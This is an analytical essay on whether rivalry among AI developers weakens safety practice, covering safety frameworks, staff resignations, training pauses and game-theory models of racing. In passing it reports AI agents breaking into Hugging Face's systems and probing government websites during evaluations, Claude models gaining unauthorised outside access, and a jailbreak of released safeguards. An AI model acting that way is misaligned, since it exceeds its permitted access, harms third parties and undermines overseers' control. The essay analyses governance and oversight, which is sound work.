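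The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. More efficient tests could find as much in less time, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Automated tests can check quickly for known dangers, but they may not replace the weeks people spend discovering new ones.

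Several companies also released models in 2025 without the usual safety documentation. The dates and explanations below come from the companies and from news reports at the time.

| Model | Released | Safety documentation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | about three weeks later | the first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | no separate safety report | it was not a frontier model |
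| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | about six weeks later | an adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

These cases are weak evidence that rivalry reduces safety. A company can test a model without publishing the results, as xAI's adviser said the company had done. We would expect late documents from a company in a hurry, but also from one that sees little benefit in publishing. None of the three explanations mentions a competitor.

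Comparing companies helps a little more, since they all face roughly the same rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, grades developers on their policies, risk management and disclosure. In its Summer 2026 index, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Both got a D+ for existential safety. If competition alone determined how careful a company was, we would expect the grades to be the same, and the overall grades of these two differ only slightly. Competition could be keeping every company's grades low, but they could equally be low because nobody knows how to prevent the worst outcomes, or because the graders set a high standard.

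The grades also combine what companies have done with what they have promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A framework does not show how long a company tested a particular model, or what it did when a test went badly.

### What departing staff describe

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic, a rival. When he resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 but never delivered it. If so, OpenAI made a substantial cut to safety work. However, Leike's complaint was about products, and a company with no competitors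 can also prefer a product that earns money to research that doesn't.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), a Chinese account of the resignation, Coxon thinks many people at OpenAI do not really understand the danger of superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic understands it better but keeps going because it fears that a less careful company will reach superintelligence first.

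Coxon attributes OpenAI's conduct largely to misjudgment and Anthropic's to rivalry. His comparison is valuable because few people have worked on frontier models at both companies. But Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He predicts that it will, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

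Money does not seem to explain what Coxon says. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and he calls Anthropic by far more responsible than OpenAI, even though he still owns OpenAI shares. He does want the companies to agree to slow down, and blaming a race that no company can leave supports that proposal better than blaming careless managers. He also complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China. If he is right, some of the pressure comes from exaggerated beliefs about what rivals will do.

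Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's main point. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Huxiu reports that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. This suggests that at least one senior person at Anthropic continues his work despite seeing a serious danger. It does not show whether Anthropic would move more slowly without rivals, because Hubinger was speaking for himself, and people may also work on a dangerous technology because they hope to make it safer or expect great benefits from it.

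David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

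Robinson blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Competition could explain OpenAI's speed, but a belief that problems can always be fixed afterwards could explain the method even if OpenAI had no rivals. That belief may have been reasonable when failures were small.

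People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees. Employees who think their company is careful have little reason to write essays about it, and critics who stay may have reason to keep quiet. Shortly before Robinson left, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes no reported connection between the dismissals and his resignation.

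Private messages from before a dispute are less open to these objections. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent him in May 2015, before they founded the company. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is the same reasoning as in the models where somebody will build the system whatever one developer does. The email helps explain why Altman wanted to enter the race, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI later skipped a test to win it. Litigants also choose which messages to put before a court.

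### Did competition contribute to the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. The company already had tools that could detect what its models intended to do, but had not applied them to this evaluation. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the system, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese financial news report by 杨.

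On that account, OpenAI failed to monitor the system because it misjudged what the system could do. No public document or witness has described anyone leaving out the monitoring to keep up with a competitor. Robinson cites the break-in as an example of the failures that trial and error produces and also complains of a sprint between launches, but this does not show that the sprint caused the lack of monitoring.

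Competition could still have played a part, because monitoring is expensive. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. A company short of computing power has a reason to monitor only what looks dangerous, and it then leaves out any activity whose danger it underestimates. Pachocki's explanation is also less damaging to OpenAI than an admission that it had weighed the risk and chosen to save money. Records of who decided against monitoring, and whether cost or deadlines came up, would settle much of the question.

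Anthropic had similar failures. Gonzales describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had mistakenly connected to the internet. The two companies made related mistakes despite their different reputations for caution. The resemblance could come from competitive pressure or from working with a new technology that surprises the people testing it, and it does not favour either explanation.

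### Withholding Mythos, then releasing Fable

The clearest case of restraint came in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave up sales that its written safety policy would have allowed. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, the company judged catastrophic risks to be low and stated that the policy did not require it to withhold the model.

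Restricting the release set Anthropic back less in the race than pausing development would have. Staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour safety review that was the company's first of its kind. Anthropic could therefore keep using the model in its own work without releasing it to the public. It was also ahead, and a leader that expects to stay ahead loses little by delaying a release. The decision shows that competition does not always force developers to release capable models immediately. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

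On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. It had said in April that it hoped to do so once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and it now announced that they were. An Anthropic product manager told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards, and that the company had wanted to make the model generally available, safely, as soon as it could.

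A rival's launch does not obviously explain when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic said the model outscored OpenAI's and Google's on all benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so it was not trying to match a better product. It may still have wanted to profit from its lead before others caught up. But it also had a financial reason unrelated to rivals, since it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering just over a week earlier, and Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as its next most advanced model.

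Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* gives a commercial explanation for these decisions. AI companies need to win users and learn from how people use their products, and Anthropic's safety measures often happen to serve those aims. The article still presents the company as sincere about its reasons and the cautious introduction of Mythos as justified. When a measure serves both safety and commercial aims, an outsider can't tell from the company's conduct whether it was motivated by sincere caution or self-interest.

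One of Fable 5's restrictions shows how hard it is to separate safety motives from competitive ones. Anthropic limited the model's usefulness for building other advanced language models, citing its worry about speeding up developers that might lack adequate safeguards. The restriction is a precaution if those developers are careless, but it is also a way to hold back competitors. Anthropic first planned to reduce the model's performance on such requests without telling users, but it dropped that plan and openly passed the requests to an older model instead.

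If rivals had hurried the release, we might expect weak safeguards, but the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic tuned the safeguards to be cautious, accepted that they would block some harmless requests, and had a less powerful model answer most of the blocked ones. In early data, this happened in at most 5% of sessions. Customers notice such restrictions, and a company trying only to win customers would have avoided them. Soon after the launch, however, somebody found a way around the safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. As a result, Anthropic disabled the model for all customers. It replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

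Anthropic did not publish a measurable standard in April, so outsiders cannot check whether it met its condition in June or relaxed it. Publishing one would have made this case a much better test of whether competition weakens precautions.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its AI training after the Hugging Face break-in, although it was losing ground commercially. In August 2026 it took a two-week break from some of its reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it also moved resources to safety work. 刘 puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and notes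 that investors were disappointed.

Models in which developers who are behind take more risks would predict the opposite of OpenAI's pause. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach a level of hacking ability at which the company's own rules required stronger protection during development. The pause was also partial, since Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the delay would affect later ones. Some online commentators suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders cannot easily rule that out.

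OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Both times, it stopped after its systems did something alarming, and no public evidence suggests that it waited for competitors to stop too. A visible failure can therefore outweigh the pressure to keep up, at least for a few weeks. It is harder to know whether developers skip precautions against dangers that have not yet caused an incident, because skipping one may leave no trace.

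## How do developers tie their safeguards to rivals' conduct?

OpenAI's written safety policy lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor is reckless, and Google and Anthropic make similar allowances in theirs. These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. They also show in advance how a company expects to respond to a careless rival. In August and September 2026, however, OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

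### Permission to do less

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model's capability as "High" if, for example, the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a clause OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it lower its requirements for that type of capability if another developer builds or releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

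OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The clause also covers "Critical" capabilities, for which OpenAI otherwise promises to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

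The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework. When it published a separate document about its legal obligations in May 2026, it described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

A less noticed passage, which may matter as much as the rival clause, has the advisory group consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That clause's conditions do not apply to this routine judgment, so a rival's carelessness could lower the standard without OpenAI announcing a change.

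Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes comparison with rivals as a normal part of its process. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It applies similar reasoning to the security of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. Google recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but can accept a lower level if that matches what other developers apply to similar models.

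Google leaves the decision to release a model to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, objects that outsiders cannot tell who that is or who could block a release. Google does not promise to tell the public when a rival's weak safeguards have influenced a decision, but it aims to inform governments if a model with critical capabilities poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

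In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" because one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not adopt them. Google has since published two more editions of the framework. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) lists six changes in the latest edition, from April 2026, and none is specifically about rivals. One raises the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, but Google may still fall short of this higher standard if its rivals do.

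Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In a footnote, however, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

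In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to address that problem. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not steal or misuse the system. Anthropic promises security research, close monitoring of its own development work and published risk reports, but it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

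Anthropic may also decide to proceed when the overall risk from the industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own systems add relatively little to it. It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve these reports. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve them too.

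| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may do less | a rival has confirmed dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards | a similar public model has weaker safeguards | industry-wide risk is high and its own systems add relatively little |
| Who decides | company leadership | an unnamed "governance function" | chief executive and safety officer, plus board and trust if the comparison is important |
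| What it must make public | the change, and support for the claim that it is still safer | nothing specific to rivals | the comparison and its role in the decision, with possible redactions |
| Must it stay safer than the rival? | yes | no | no |

### Promises to do more

Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that make AI progress about twice as fast.

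- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed to do so.
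- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises are written commitments to conditional restraint. The promise about having a lead also fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. None of the promises requires a delay when the race is close and even one capable competitor is careless, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

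OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them, whereas Anthropic promises to match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Suppose two developers adopt the same clause and neither can tell how careful the other is. Both would stay careful under OpenAI's clause, but under Anthropic's neither would have promised to wait, and each might need the other to demonstrate its caution first.

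OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company made this promise because it worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

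The charter does not contradict the 2025 clause, because the charter concerns a careful rival and the clause concerns a careless one. The charter's promise, if credible, would change a rival's payoffs. A developer close to success would no longer need to cut precautions to stay ahead of OpenAI, and could even gain OpenAI's help by being careful. But a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise, because OpenAI would decide whether the rival qualified and would have to give up its own chance of finishing first to keep its word.

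### Does one developer's caution reduce the danger?

Anthropic defends its new approach by arguing that if one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic thinks this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

How much a lone developer's caution achieves depends on the type of danger. If a rival has released an unprotected model that can help terrorists make a weapon, another company prevents little harm by making an equally capable model refuse, because terrorists can use the rival's. Caution does more to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a second developer, if careless, would add an independent 10% chance, bringing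 the total risk to 19%. By being careful, the second developer removes 9 percentage points, almost as much as the 10 it would remove if the rival were perfectly safe.

Google's rules partly reflect this difference. Google counts rivals' weaker safeguards when assessing misuse, but does not list them among the factors for judging its safeguards against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It still allows comparisons with rivals for the security of the weights. OpenAI's clause also covers AI that can improve itself, and Anthropic's rules on comparison apply to catastrophic risks generally. In both cases, the company could excuse a danger it would be adding by arguing that someone else would cause the harm anyway.

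The argument about influence has a different weakness. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it. Altman made an early version of the argument in a 2015 email about reaching advanced AI before Google. If three developers each believe they are the most responsible, each will conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going.

Rival clauses can also trigger each other, because a company that lowers its safeguards may give the next company a reason to lower its own. If developers could measure each other's safeguards perfectly and always stayed slightly above the weakest, the decline would stop at the weakest developer's level. It can go further if they underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and two developers each aim to be 1 point above the other but underestimate the other's score by 10%. If one is at 60,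 the other sees 54 and settles at 55. The first then sees 49.5 and drops to 50.5. Both continue down towards 10 while each believes it is the safer one.

OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts and share its evidence would make this spiral less likely. Its requirement not to "meaningfully" increase overall risk is a weaker protection, because small increases add up. If developers consider one extra percentage point of risk too small to matter, ten successive cuts to safeguards could add 10 points without anyone breaking a rule.

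It is also unclear how far rivals can rely on promises that a company can rewrite. Anthropic has issued nine editions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revisions added checks, such as the trust's power to request outside reviews. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes within Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky may be right that a rigid promise can turn out to be unwise, but a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Anthropic will do under pressure, which is harder to predict from a goal than from a commitment.

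### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, many leaders of these companies asked for restraint that would apply to everyone. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,386 employees who signed it included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down yet, and it describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

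Signing does not change what a company would gain by racing, and it is not good evidence that the company wants to hold back. In the RAND stag hunt, a country that accelerates gets a payoff of 5 if its rival holds back and 3 if the rival also accelerates, so even a country that secretly plans to race would want its rival to believe in mutual restraint.

The statement may still affect what developers expect of each other, and in a stag hunt that can be enough to change their choices. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. The signatories are also employees, many of whom would be hard to replace. Their employers would have more to lose by racing if enough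 signatories were willing to follow Coxon and resign over a lack of caution, but nobody knows how many would.

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm it, rather than stopping.

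He also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently, so researchers could have learned little about those problems from them. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a claim about payoffs, since delay in Gan's model benefits developers only if they learn from it. A rival that came to share Amodei's view would see more benefit in slowing down, even without being offered a reward.

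Amodei proposes three steps, but Anthropic will take only one of them on its own. It will give outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, the kind of access employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

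Embedded evaluators would make it less profitable to break a pacing agreement secretly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they do not slow anyone down by themselves. Until such an agreement exists, they can mainly hold each company to its own policy, and those policies allow weaker safeguards when rivals are careless.

The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, some of which would need government support because of legal obstacles such as antitrust law. He also wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News reports that he thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to achieve. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that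 improves itself would be harder still. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is plausible if its rivals also slow down, but a country that slowed alone would fall further behind every month.

OpenAI's leaders reached a similar position. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In late November he suggested that companies adopt shared limits and measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* words before seeing it, its perplexity is

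exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)/*N*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every correct word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this idea by proposing that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under their proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI argues that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules, and says its own September pause had "a real competitive cost".

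However, Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The missing penalty matters most if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In RAND's example of that game, a country gets 6 if both hold back and 7 if it alone accelerates. An agreement with no penalty would not change those payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

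Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of progress, because it reflects only how well a model predicts text. A company at the limit could keep training its models to complete tasks, so long as they became no better at predicting text. Such a limit would change the payoff from one kind of progress and push companies towards another, which might be no safer.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores with his proposal, as Constantin notes. This gives rivals information as well as expressing a preference. If other companies did the same, the scores could help them monitor a future agreement. Without an agreement, the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that publishing scores could make the race more dangerous if the scores showed that the leading companies were nearly level.

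Sceptics doubt these proposals for different reasons. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks a pause is impossible "because the Chinese won't pause", and adds that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". His view corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the two-developer game, where being fast is the best reply to a fast rival at almost any risk. Statements by American companies would therefore not change his conclusion, though credible evidence that China would hold back might.

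Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, questions the companies' sincerity. Curi and colleagues quote him complaining that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Lobbying is a useful test of sincerity because it can affect payoffs directly. A company that wants rules to bind its rivals as well as itself should support enforceable ones.

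Others suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledges that people make this accusation whenever Anthropic argues for regulation.

Whether a shared limit favours the leaders depends on its design. Expensive evaluations burden small companies most, which is why Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. A ceiling on capability, like the one Altman and Brockman propose, stops the leader first and gives others time to catch up. A speed limit that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the existing ranking. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United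 States' lead in AI". Companies that are behind have good reason to distrust this, but it also means that pacing requires less sacrifice from the leaders, whose agreement any such plan would need.

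## Could misjudged risk explain the same failures?

When the leaders of AI companies ask for a slowdown that binds everyone, they imply that they would be more careful if their rivals were. But a bad enough catastrophe would kill the winner too, so a simpler explanation for why they keep building may be that they don't think one is likely. In that case, rivalry would be a minor cause of their risk-taking, or an excuse for it.

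Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold a version of this view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. An online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, asks why anyone is trying to build it. They see "a grain of truth" in the answer that someone else would build it anyway. But they think it matters more that people are too optimistic, get used to enormous risks, and don't fully believe their own warnings.

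### Is it irrational to race if the winner dies too?

Tan's model offers a reply to the simplest form of the argument. If somebody will build the system anyway, and it is equally dangerous whoever builds it, a developer is no safer for losing the race. This reply gets weaker as the danger grows, because winning is worth less.

Take the version of the two-developer game in which only the winner's system is dangerous, and suppose the rival is racing. A developer that also races has an even chance of winning. If it holds back, it loses, but the outcome may be slightly safer, for instance because the rival feels less hurried. If *r* is the chance of catastrophe when both race and *e* is the developer's enmity, holding back pays when it lowers that chance by more than

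(1 − *r*) × *e* / (2(1 − *e*)).

| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Reduction needed if enmity is 0.5 | Reduction needed if enmity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no reduction is enough | 5 points |
| 25% | no reduction is enough | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 0.6 points |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 0.06 points |

A developer that puts the danger at 99%, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, should hold back if doing so helps even slightly. One that puts it at 25% and has an enmity of 0.5 should race even if holding back would remove the danger completely. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the second developer is acting sensibly on an estimate that is far too low.

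However, an enmity of 0.5 is very high when the catastrophe is human extinction, since it means coming second is half as bad as everybody dying. A leader whose enmity is closer to 0.1, and who believes the risk is 25%, would race only if they thought holding back would lower the risk by less than about four percentage points. Many leaders may believe that about their own company. An employee can believe it even more easily about resigning, because one engineer's resignation hardly changes the risk.

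### What leaders say about the odds

Several people who run or founded AI companies have said publicly that the danger is large. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) and *Making Sense of the Death Race* collect some of these statements, and the table adds two from September 2026.

| Who | When | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI is "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
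| Sam Altman, soon to co-found OpenAI | 2015 | superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | June 2025 | the risk is "actually pretty high" |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | July 2025 | AI will most likely be good (he has put the risk as high as 20%) |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
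| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | September 2026 | nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | the chance of human extinction within a decade is over 10% |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed, putting the risk below 0.01% in 2024. The estimates are also hard to compare because they refer to different events over different periods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty".

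These are also estimates of the total danger from AI, whereas a developer deciding whether to hurry needs to know how much danger its own haste adds. Amodei could believe both that the total is 25% and that Anthropic adds 1 percentage point to it, or even reduces it. So a leader who publicly gives a high estimate and keeps building isn't necessarily insincere or knowingly taking a large risk because of rivals.

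Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Pichai is optimistic because he thinks the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. He could be right, but a developer that expects others to rally has less reason to slow down first.

### Do leaders act on their own estimates?

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these people don't feel what they say. They point out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers make small talk about double-digit percentage chances of extinction. They also note that in 2015 a warning about the end of the world could attract money and respect. They present this account of people's psychology as a guess.

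Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes nearly the opposite view from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. He says that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express more fear in private. If so, the risk estimates they give in public are too low rather than exaggerated. However, Coxon wants a slowdown, and outsiders cannot check private conversations.

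A resignation is better evidence of what someone believes than a risk estimate, because the person gives up a job. In *Sounding an AI Alarm*, Choe reports that Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team days after Coxon resigned, described colleagues who feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". He said they fear that if their company stopped, less conscientious people would take its place. If the most worried people resign or never join, those left to decide how fast to go will be more optimistic than the field as a whole.

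Pachocki (2026) gives the clearest statement of the argument from rivalry by a serving executive in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but adds that he does not mean that greatly accelerating such research is "the right collective action". Like the race models, he separates what is best for OpenAI from what is best for everyone. He also gives a reason to continue that does not depend on winning, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI. As an executive, he has an interest in making the company's choices look forced, but he also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

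Musk's account of his own decision also fits the rivalry explanation, at least in part. In June 2025 he said that fear of making "Terminator real" had slowed him down for years, until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". By this account, he changed his mind about what other people would do, not about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Musk's belief and describes racers who fear catastrophe as "stuck in a collective action problem". But in July 2025 Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it, a kind of curiosity that doesn't depend on having rivals.

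Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to doubt the argument from rivalry. Researchers now say that China would build superintelligence if they did not, but nobody said so when OpenAI began. This is a fair objection to the argument about China, but not to rivalry in general, because Altman's 2015 email to Musk already gave beating Google as a reason to start.

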